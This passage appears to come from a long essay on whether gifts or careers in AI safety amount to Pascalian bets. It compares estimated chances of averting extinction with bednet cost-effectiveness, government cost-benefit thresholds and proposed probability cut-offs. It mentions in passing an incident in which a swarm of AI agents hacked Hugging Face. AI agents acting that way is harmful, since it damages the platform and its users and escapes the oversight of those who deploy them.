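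Older models gave even more varied estimates of the chance that a researcher joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would change the outcome. One model's estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, and another's from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Someone who accepts the highest estimates has little reason to worry that such a career is a Pascalian bet. At the lowest estimates, a whole career has about as much effect as a single $10,000 gift does in the middle illustration.

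### Why careers and large gifts differ from small ones

A career is more likely than a donation to change the outcome, in large part because it contributes much more work. Dividing the 2025 funding by the 2025 headcount gives about $500,000 per worker per year. This figure is rough, because companies and governments employ some of these people and because donations also pay for computing and offices. At that price, $10,000 buys about a week of one person's work, and a twenty-year career contains about a thousand such weeks. If the career has one chance in 110,000 of making the difference, the week has about one in 110 million. This result agrees with the middle illustration, which is encouraging, but they agree partly because of the assumption that the field removes one percentage point.

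Some jobs also direct far more money than they cost. The advertisement for grantmakers at Coefficient Giving says that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, which is equivalent to 3,000 gifts of $10,000. If each gift has one chance in 100 million of changing the outcome, the grantmaker's first year has about one chance in 33,000.

Only part of that effect is due to the grantmaker. The next-best candidate might have directed most of the same money to most of the same places, and the advertisement's claim that a missing grantmaker leaves millions unspent comes from people trying to recruit one. Unspent money can also be granted later, though the delay may make it less useful if the decisive years are close. If only a tenth of the effect is due to her, her first year still does as much as 300 small gifts.

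A small gift can look just as powerful when it funds grants that help people change careers. BlueDot's career grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to Manifund. If each grant creates one new safety career of average value, a $10,000 donation has between a 1 in 2.2 million and a 1 in 220,000 chance of making the difference, which is better than in the optimistic illustration.

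This estimate is too optimistic because it counts the donor's spending on training but not the twenty years of salary that other people will have to pay. Many recipients would also have changed careers without the grant. If only one in five changed because of it, and those people became median workers, the chance falls to between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, which is still respectable. Cost models for building up the field can easily be off by a factor of fifty if they leave out such adjustments, so donors have reason to ask whether a quoted figure includes them.

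Large gifts can create a substantial organisation, which small ones seldom can. Coefficient's current call for founders offers $200,000 to $2 million to get started, and $20 million to $200 million for groups ready to grow. A large donor can also choose what the organisation is for. Several thousand small donors could do the same if someone persuaded them to agree on a plan.

### Four steps from a president

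How much Thornley's four degrees of separation should reassure a donor depends on how much influence survives each step. Suppose you raise a concern that must pass through four steps to reach a president, and each step has one chance in ten of passing it on persuasively. It then arrives one time in 10,000. If a president who takes it seriously has one chance in 1,000 of averting a catastrophe, your chance of making the difference is one in 10 million. That is better than the central guess for $10,000, and it takes only a conversation. But if each step has one chance in a hundred, your chance falls to one in 100 billion. Neither guess about the steps is unreasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of 10,000.

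People who want AI development to go faster are also about four steps from the president, and some employ lobbyists. The balance of all these messages reaches the president, so one more worried person may have less effect than calculated, or may even annoy someone.

The argument works better as advice to remove some of the steps between a person and the decision. On the same assumptions, someone who takes a job two steps closer to the decision multiplies her chance of changing the outcome by a hundred if each step passes on a tenth of the influence, and by ten thousand if each passes on a hundredth. This is another reason why a few careers may be worth vastly more than the average, and why Thornley's point is stronger for someone willing to move to Washington than for someone deciding whether to donate.

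Donors can still have a fairly direct influence on AI companies by funding people who already have access to them. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked for help from Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Because OpenAI made the request, Redwood did not have to rely on a message being relayed through several conversations. Coefficient has since announced a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years, of which $10,000 would be about one part in 7,000. It is harder to estimate how much Redwood's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

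## Whether the case needs a vast future

Premise (2) of the critics' argument is that the vastness of the stakes is the only reason to make the gift. But the central guess is that a $10,000 donation has a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today. Even if the donor ignores the trillions of descendants who might follow, the gift saves about 82 lives in expectation (8.2 billion divided by 100 million).

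### The break-even point

Malaria bednets are a demanding standard of comparison because few ways of saving lives are as cheap or as well studied. In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the nets should avert about 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted, or 2.4 lives saved per $10,000, close to the 2.5 that Kosonen used in 2022.

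To match bednets, a $10,000 gift to AI safety must therefore lower the probability of everyone's death by 2.4 in 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 3.4 billion. The three cases from the previous section compare as follows.

| Chance that $10,000 changes the outcome | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive today | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | about a third |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | about 34 times |
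| 1 in 5 million | 1,640 | about 675 times |

So the comparison depends on the probability estimate, and the estimates differ by a factor of 2,000. The bednet figure is much less uncertain, since the middle half of GiveWell's range for the cost-effectiveness of the Congo grant spans only a factor of four.

Even the lowest estimate in the table doesn't make premise (2) true. If $10,000 saves 0.8 lives, each life costs about $12,000. That is worse than bednets but better than most things people do with $10,000, and it doesn't depend on benefits to future generations. A donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds and cares only about people alive today should buy bednets, but she has no reason to think that a gift to AI safety would be worthless.

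The break-even chance also depends on the cost of saving a life with bednets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average for its 2022–2024 bednet grants at $5,500, which lowers the required chance to 1 in 4.5 billion. An extra donation today might save fewer lives than that average implies. GiveWell rates the Congo grant at 16 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, but will fund anything above 6 times. If the donor's $10,000 goes to a programme that barely qualifies, it saves roughly 0.9 lives, and a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction saves nearly as many in expectation.

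For careers the comparison is less close. The previous section estimated the median safety worker's chance of changing the outcome at about one in a million, assuming the field removes one percentage point of risk. In expectation, that saves 8,200 lives. The same person would have to donate about $34 million to save as many with bednets.

### Whether eight billion lives are already too many

A critic could reply that eight billion lives are also a vast stake. The donor still has a 99.999999% chance of achieving nothing, and it may seem irrelevant that the number of lives at stake comes from a census rather than a guess about the size of the future population.

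That is a fair objection to acting on very small chances, which is the subject of premise (3). But when the stakes are capped, a mugger can no longer answer every doubt by promising more. If only people alive today count, a stranger who asks for $5 to save the world can't offer more than 8.2 billion lives. Spending $5 on bednets saves about 0.0012 lives, so to beat that, he has to persuade you that his chance of success is better than about one in 7 trillion. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, so under this cap he would have refused.

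One in 7 trillion is still a very low threshold, and many people would refuse the stranger at much better odds. But having a threshold means the donor needs evidence about probabilities, because she can't make up for a lack of it by imagining a larger future.

### Years of life and partial catastrophes

The AI gift looks somewhat better when we count deaths than when we count years of life. Most of the people the Congo nets save will be children under five, according to Coefficient Giving (2026), which is paying for most of the grant. If each of them gains 60 years, and the average person alive today has 45 years left, the AI gift needs about one chance in 2.5 billion of preventing extinction to match the nets in expected years of life saved.

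The date of the catastrophe matters more. Greaves and MacAskill's figures are for the coming century, and someone with 45 years left would lose nothing in a catastrophe 60 years from now. If the danger is spread evenly over a hundred years, she has a 45% chance of still being alive when it strikes, and would then lose 22 or 23 years on average. Her expected loss is therefore about ten years instead of 45. The break-even chance rises to roughly 1 in 570 million. The central guess is still five or six times higher than that, but Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is now about 18 times too low.

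This adjustment is probably too severe, because it gives no weight to people who will be born before the catastrophe. Extinction in 2090 would kill billions of people who don't exist yet. Killing them is different from failing to create them, and a donor can care about their deaths without having a view on whether it would be good to fill the galaxy with people.

Existential catastrophes needn't kill everyone, since many people might live through a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If only half of the catastrophes that the gift might prevent are lethal, the central estimate falls from 82 lives to 41, though preventing the other half would also spare people any suffering they would have lived through. A disaster that kills five billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild may not count as existential, but for people alive today it is more than half as bad as extinction. A donor who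 gives for their sake should add the chance of averting such disasters, which the estimates in the previous section leave out.

### How much future is enough

Suppose the donor counts future people but distrusts predictions of space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen uses the example of Shivani, an imaginary donor borrowed from Greaves and MacAskill, who has $10,000 and could save 2.5 lives by spending it on bednets. For each of three ways of reducing extinction risk, Kosonen calculates how many people must be expected to live more than a century from now for the gift to add more than 2.5 lives to that distant future. She assumes a steady population of 11 billion, with each person living for 80 years.

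| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in risk | Future lives needed | Expected human lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

A gift to asteroid detection saves less than a millionth of a life among people alive today, so the case for it does need a vast future. On a low estimate of its effect, a gift to AI safety also falls short of bednets if only people alive today count, but it needs only 25 billion future people, about three times the number now living, to match them.

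The 265-year figure starts from 25 billion lives of 80 years, which take up about 182 years if 11 billion people are alive at a time. Those years must come after the first hundred, and humanity may not survive that long. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity needs an expected lifespan of 265 years to have 182 expected years after the first century. That lifespan corresponds to a risk of 0.38% a year, or about 31% a century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risk over the next century at one in six, which is well below 31%.

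If humanity lasts for 87,000 years, a figure based on natural dangers alone, about 12 trillion people are still to come, and the same gift is worth about 1,200 future lives. That future is large but entirely on Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives is nearly 10³⁹ times as large.

Two assumptions in Kosonen's comparison can be disputed. The first is that bringing a future person into existence is worth as much as saving a child from malaria. Many people think that failing to create someone is no loss at all, and they can use the calculation for people alive today instead. The second is how long humanity will last. If the risk of extinction is a constant 50% a century, the expected number of people beyond the first hundred years drops to about 10 billion, and a gift with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction adds only one life in expectation.

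### Thorstad's objection

That last result is one case of a more general problem that Thorstad describes in *High risk, low reward*. He uses a simple model from Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. A hypothetical gift removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

The gift lowers the probability of extinction this century by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives the century, it gets this century's value plus the expected value of all the centuries after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The value of the gift is therefore

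*f* × *r* × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but surviving this century leads to a shorter expected future. These effects cancel out, so eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth exactly one extra century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. A donation that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might well be better.

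More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, and each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then still worth only half of the present century. If centuries are instead equally valuable, removing a tenth of the risk from every century is worth five ninths of a century. In both cases the work would be more valuable if the starting risk were lower, which is awkward for people who argue that AI safety has astronomical importance because the danger is so great.

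If the danger is temporary, the value of reducing it depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. That value drops to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

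He doubts that the danger will pass, mainly because people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. Another argument is that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety, but it assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most of the worry is about technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a machine that had taken control of Earth.

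Thorstad's list leaves out the reply that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by letting a single authority manage the other risks. He mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. But many people who give to AI safety expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer. Their forecast of the danger therefore includes its end within a century or two. This is still a forecast, though, and the hope that powerful AI will bring lasting safety needs evidence of its own.

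In his model, a century with 11 billion people living for 80 years each is worth about 14 billion lives. If the total risk stays at 20% a century, a gift with one chance in 100 million of working, the central guess, is worth about 690 lives. If the risk falls to 0.1% a century after two centuries, the gift is worth about 110,000. Whether the danger passes therefore changes the answer by a factor of 160, but both figures are far above the 2.4 lives that bednets save. Even a gift with one chance in 10 billion is worth about 7 lives if the risk never falls.

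Thorstad's argument is effective against the claim that any reduction in existential risk, however slight, beats everything else, but much less effective against the claim that a particular donation is a good one. He allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says that his arguments do little to challenge such work.

### What governments would pay

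Governments already have a procedure for deciding how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death, and it does not count distant descendants. Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Starting mostly from Ord's estimates, they calculate about a 1.85% chance that one of these kills at least five billion people in the next decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying that way, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

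They propose a long list of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They claim that the whole list would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefits follow in a few steps:

- Since at least five ninths of the world's population would die, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
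- The US Department of Transportation values a life saved through small reductions in risk at $11.8 million, with a low figure of $7 million. At the low figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

That exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

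The weak point is the estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. The paper defends it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the estimate but gives little reason to believe it. The paper also doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from AI safety and governance, which account for at most $10 billion of the budget, so the result for AI in particular is unclear.

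Economic models that deal only with AI reach similar conclusions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a rough lower bound on that spending, with no weight on future generations. It assumes that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8% of national income a year. Again, nobody has measured the first number, and Jones finds that spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger completely.

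All of this supports public spending more directly than a private gift, partly because the tests differ. A US agency may spend $7 million or more to save a life, while bednets save one for $4,100. If Shulman and Thornley's measures cut the risk by 0.1 points, they save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If they cut it by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Either would be a bargain for a government, but a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should still prefer the nets. Similarly, a gift with one chance in 10 billion of preventing extinction has a benefit to Americans alone of about $230,000 before discounting, even at the lowest official value of a life. It therefore passes the government's test more than twenty times over but fails the bednet test by a factor of three.

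The government's spending also differs from a private donation. Its $400 billion buys at least a one in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which hardly anyone would call Pascalian, and the taxpayers who provide the money are among the people it protects. A private donor bears the full cost of her $10,000 gift, and at the central guess it lowers her own risk of death by one in 100 million, which is worth about 12 cents at the official rate. Nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, which is the usual reason for funding such things through taxes.

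A donor can make some use of the argument by funding people who try to persuade governments to act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a $10 billion public programme on AI safety would have one chance in 10,000 of averting a catastrophe, and that a $10,000 gift to a policy group would have one chance in 10,000 of getting the programme passed. The donor's chance of averting the catastrophe would be one in 100 million, the same as the central guess. But her gift would work only if an unlikely political success were followed by an unlikely technical one, and the government's cost-benefit analysis covers only the technical one.

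## Ordinary precautions against very small risks

According to premise (3), people should refuse bets that almost certainly achieve nothing and are justified only by vast stakes. But a seatbelt almost certainly achieves nothing on any given drive, and nobody thinks that drivers who wear one have fallen for a Pascalian mugging. Anyone who defends the premise has to say how small a chance is too small. The chances that sensible people already act on are a natural place to look for the answer.

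### One in a million

Gregory Lewis proposes one in a million as the threshold for calling a risk Pascalian. He had heard people say that working on a risk of only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager, which he thinks is a mistake. A lower probability makes the work proportionally less valuable, but it doesn't justify dismissing it, because people routinely guard or insure against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million and consider this prudent.

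Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so a typical flight has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing one. Hardly any of these failures kill anyone. The latest fatal cases Lewis could find were in the 1990s, and he takes one in a million flights as a comfortable upper limit on how often they happen. Airlines still fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and crews plan for one before each take-off. Careful design and inspection also keep the chance of a building collapsing in a given year to perhaps one in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to wreck the planet, though Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

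These are all baseline risks, and the chance that any single precaution makes the difference is lower. If a pilot's briefing removes a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk, it saves one flight in 10 million. So pilots already act, with their passengers' approval, on chances of making a difference that are below Lewis's threshold.

Aviation differs from AI safety, though, because there are a great many flights. Suppose an accident investigator's work prevents one crash in every 100 million flights. Even at only 10 million flights a year, that is one crash every ten years, so over a long career she very probably saves a planeload of people. A donor with a one in 100 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe gets no such repetition. The example shows that tiny chances are worth acting on when they recur often enough to make a benefit likely, but Lewis needs to show that they are worth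 acting on even without that repetition.

Asteroids are a closer comparison, since humanity would not get a second try after a collision that killed everyone. Kosonen gives figures for continuing the search for large asteroids. Astronomers have found nearly all those more than 10 km across, which leaves about one chance in 150 million of a collision with one this century. Perhaps one such collision in a hundred would cause extinction. Finding the rest would cost up to $1.2 billion. If that removed 5% of the remaining risk, the whole programme would have one chance in 300 billion of preventing extinction. The central guess for a single $10,000 gift to AI safety is about 3,000 times higher.

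If people support asteroid defence at those odds, they accept much lower odds of making a difference than AI donors do. But their support probably doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Smaller asteroids hit more often, and the one NASA struck in its 2022 deflection test was about the size that could destroy a city. Lewis accepts that asteroid specialists might do more good elsewhere, but he argues that this would be because the calculations came out badly for their work, and that you have to do the calculations to find out.

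### Helmets, seatbelts and the drive to the shops

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar comparison with road safety. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet or a seatbelt to reduce that risk is not fanatical. They argue that society has a much higher chance than that of affecting the distant future, since their lower bound for $1 billion of spending on AI safety is 1 in 100,000.

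They are less sure about individuals. At one chance in 10 billion for a $10,000 gift, they doubt that we would find everyday decisions that rely on so low a probability and still seem reasonable. Their closest example is fastening a seatbelt for a one-mile drive. If the belt prevents a third of deaths, it lowers the driver's risk of death by about one in a billion, though they concede that this may not be why people wear one. They are inclined to trust our judgment about society and distrust our intuitions about very low probabilities. That suits their conclusion, but they can point to psychological research that supports distrusting those intuitions.

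People sometimes guard against small risks on the road and sometimes ignore them. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith imagines finding that he is missing an ingredient while cooking. In deciding whether to drive to the shops, he would consider how long the trip takes and whether they are open, but not seriously consider whether he might cause a fatal accident on such a short, familiar drive. He calls a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough that we may legitimately leave it out of a decision.

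This is decent evidence about what a cook considers, but weak evidence that people should ignore small probabilities. At one death per million 500-mile drives, a two-mile trip has about one chance in 250 million of killing the driver. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, which puts the cost of that risk at about 5 cents. A cook who counted this cost and doubled it to cover the danger to other people would still drive to the shops.

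### Where others have drawn the line

Kosonen collects three other thresholds, two from eighteenth-century France (the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet) and one from the philosopher Bradley Monton. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The last two columns of the table compare each threshold with the earlier estimates for an average safety career and a $10,000 gift.

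| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Career (1 in 110,000) | Gift (1 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore | Fails | Fails |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which keeps nobody awake | Passes | Fails |
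| Lewis | 1 in 1 million | People routinely take precautions against risks down to about this size | Passes | Fails |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, which he treats as zero | Passes | Passes |

The career estimate only narrowly passes Condorcet's test, and it fails if the field now has 2,000 people. The estimate for the median worker is right at Lewis's threshold.

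Every estimate for a $10,000 gift is below one in a million, including the optimistic one of 1 in 5 million. At the central guess, a donor would have to give $1 million to reach that level. But every estimate is above Monton's threshold, most of them far above it. Even one in a quadrillion, which Greaves and MacAskill consider unreasonably pessimistic, is twice his threshold.

Failing Lewis's test matters less than failing the others, because he claims only that risks above his threshold are *not* Pascalian. He doesn't say where Pascalian risks begin, though he thinks one in 10 billion could reasonably count. That is the lower bound for a $10,000 gift, and the central guess falls in the range he doesn't classify.

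The highest threshold in the table is about 200 billion times the lowest, and neither is attractive. Buffon's would have drivers ignore the risk of a 500-mile trip, and would have governments ignore a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, makes this a general complaint: it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual long-term projects without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. (He thinks it equally naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at one chance in a quadrillion.)

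Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion has the opposite problem, because it is too low to rule out some muggings. It lets Pascal refuse the mugger in Bostrom's story, whom he gives a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of delivering. But Smith describes a mugger who demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he can and will do it, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation. That chance is far above Monton's threshold, so the threshold gives no reason to keep the wallet. It is also ten times lower than the central guess for a $10,000 gift to AI risk reduction and ten times higher than the lower bound. No threshold separates this mugger from AI giving on every reasonable estimate, so a donor who thinks they differ must also consider the reasons for believing each probability.

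### Whether the trouble is the probability or the price

The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seatbelt or helmet requires almost no sacrifice. It is more like picking up a free lottery ticket than like giving up a career, or most of a charitable budget, for a tiny chance of success. Pascal's original wager also required a large sacrifice, a life of religious devotion, and a person might balk at that even if she gave God's existence a 1% chance.

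This objection is about price. If fastening a seatbelt cost $10,000 a trip, hardly anyone would do it, though the chance of a crash would be the same. Few people would refuse to spend a penny to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, but a rule that treated such chances as zero would forbid even that. Someone who would pay a penny but not $10,000 is weighing the cost against the benefit, so she needs to know how much risk reduction her money buys.

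A footnote in the post does part of this calculation for a version of the AI case with a large future population. It finds that the seatbelt comparison would hold if putting on a belt were about a billionth as bad as dying. The author feels that putting on a belt is less bad than that, but doesn't much trust an intuition about so small a number. At $11.8 million a life, a billionth of a death is worth 1.2 cents, or about two seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour. Fastening a seatbelt takes roughly that long, so the comparison is better than the author thinks.

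The argument also works without assuming a large future population. The donor's $10,000 could have saved 2.4 lives through bednets, which is less than a billionth of the 8.2 billion lives she is trying to protect. Relative to what it protects, her gift is a smaller sacrifice than wearing a seatbelt, though it is also less likely to help. At the central guess, it saves 34 times as many lives in expectation as bednets would have, about the same ratio of benefit to cost as wearing a seatbelt for a 50-mile drive.

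A critic might reply that the driver gives up only two seconds of her time, while the donor gives up two or three lives that she could have expected to save. On this view, long shots are fine when they require little sacrifice, but a serious sacrifice needs a decent chance of success, and no prize is large enough to make up for a poor chance. The seatbelt example doesn't refute this view, because wearing a seatbelt is never a serious sacrifice. Simulators and spare engines are expensive, but airlines spread the cost over millions of flights and can be confident of saving lives.

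### Five hundred short drives

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises a second objection, which applies to probability thresholds as well as to the seatbelt comparison. A 500-mile drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and a one-mile drive has a two-in-a-billion chance. A driver who ignores every risk below one in a million would wear a seatbelt on the 500-mile drive but not on 500 one-mile drives, although the total danger is the same. She could even treat the long drive as 500 short ones, decide separately at the start of each mile, and never wear a seatbelt.

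A lower threshold doesn't help, because she can always divide the journey more finely. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) argues more generally that ignoring improbable states is "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that people will act differently depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

Buffon's reason for his threshold overlooks how small risks add up when they are repeated. A man who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, which is why he might ignore the risk on any given day and still buy life insurance. Lewis estimates that crossing the road without looking adds about eight chances in a million of serious injury each time, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who did it once a day for 60 years would have about a one-in-six chance of being badly hurt.

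The post's solution is to judge the habit of wearing a seatbelt instead of a single trip. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so a lifelong habit passes every test in the table. Judging the habit also makes practical sense because today's decision affects later trips. A driver who talks herself out of the seatbelt today can use the same argument tomorrow.

Lewis accepts that his original threshold was too strict and amends it. Under the amended test, a risk isn't Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the acts that reduce it. The test still excludes some cases. If the aim is to prevent extinction, the search for the remaining large asteroids fails it even when all $1.2 billion is counted together.

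Adding up repeated gifts helps a regular donor less than she might hope. If she gives $10,000 a year for 40 years, and each gift has a one in 100 million chance of success, her combined chance is about one in 2.5 million. She would need to give $25,000 a year to reach one in a million. The number of $10,000 gifts needed to reach that level ranges from five on the optimistic estimate to 10,000 on the lower bound.

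A career passes much more easily, but only because it combines about a thousand weeks of work. Each week costs about $10,000 and does about as much as a gift of that size. Nobody would tell a safety researcher to skip a week because that week's work falls below the threshold. If she can count the week as part of her career, it seems odd that the donor who pays for it can't. One difference is that the other weeks depend on other people's money, which the donor doesn't control.

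## How well grounded the estimates are

The estimate of one in 100 million for a $10,000 gift comes from multiplying guesses, unlike the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive, which comes from counting deaths among the millions of people who make such trips. Some people think this is the real problem with donating to AI risk reduction. They consider a bet Pascalian if its probability is made up, regardless of how large or small it is.

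The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a criterion of this kind in reply to Lewis's threshold of one in a million. He thought the threshold was useful, but that much smaller probabilities could also be acceptable. He suggested that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously tiny and not robustly grounded in evidence. For example, suppose an election affects *N* people and each voter has about one chance in *N* of deciding it. Voting seems just as worthwhile when *N* is a billion as when it is a thousand, and well-understood models support the estimate of each voter's chance. Chappell would also act on one chance in a trillion that a new asteroid search would prevent extinction, if the estimate came from good astronomical data. The mugger's probability is different because it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

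Lewis agreed that grounding matters, but he thought doubts about an estimate's grounding should lower the estimate, not disqualify it. In his view, someone who finds AI risk outlandish might cut her estimate a hundredfold or more, and should then treat the result like any other probability. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects that this treats two bets as equal even when the reasoning behind one is much less certain, and that people should hesitate more over the less certain one. Hesitating makes sense if it means investigating before giving, since a little research can change a poorly grounded estimate a lot. But if the lowered estimate already includes every doubt, and there is nothing more to find out, hesitating counts the same doubt twice.

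Doubt doesn't always lower an estimate, which complicates Lewis's approach. If an estimate of one in 100 million is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average is about one in 20 million, five times higher than the original. Giving equal weight to the three earlier cases (one in 10 billion, one in 100 million and one in 5 million) produces an average of one in 14 million, and 95% of that comes from the optimistic case. So a donor who wants her doubts to count against the gift needs a reason to distrust high estimates more than low ones.

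### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave a reason to discount poorly grounded estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky describes a beer-rating site that handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average score, 3.66. That formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

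The imaginary reviews represent a *prior*, which is what you would expect before seeing any evidence about this particular beer. Karnofsky thinks estimates of how much good a donation does need the same treatment. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the formula is simple. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. The adjusted estimate is

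(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, with more weight on the more precise of the two. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 1,000. If the standard error of that estimate is also 1,000, the adjusted estimate is (1 + 0.001) / 1.000001, or about 1.001, which is almost the same as the prior mean. If the standard error is only 10, or 1% of the estimate, the adjusted estimate is (1 + 10) / 1.01, or about 10.9, which is still far below 1,000.

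Karnofsky uses the formula to answer Pascal's mugger. With a prior mean of zero, a claim of *X* whose error is as large as *X* has an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1). That is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and 0.001 when *X* is 1,000, so the mugger lowers the adjusted value of his offer by promising more. A flat discount doesn't have this effect. If you decide that the mugger is 99.99% likely to be talking nonsense, he can cancel the discount by multiplying his promise by 10,000.

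Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but that a normal distribution was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* develops this reply at length. A normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean. For the estimate of 1,000 in the example above, that factor has more than 200,000 digits. Anyone with that prior was practically certain in advance that no action could be worth 1,000, which is why the evidence fails to persuade her.

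Real differences between charities are much larger than a normal prior allows. The post quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. A prior with a heavier tail, in which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible, fits these differences better. In one of the post's examples, the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars follows a power law, with one charity in 1,000 saving at least 1,000 lives and one in a million saving at least 100,000. Good evidence can overcome odds of a million to one, as it does when people recognize a friend they run into in a foreign city.

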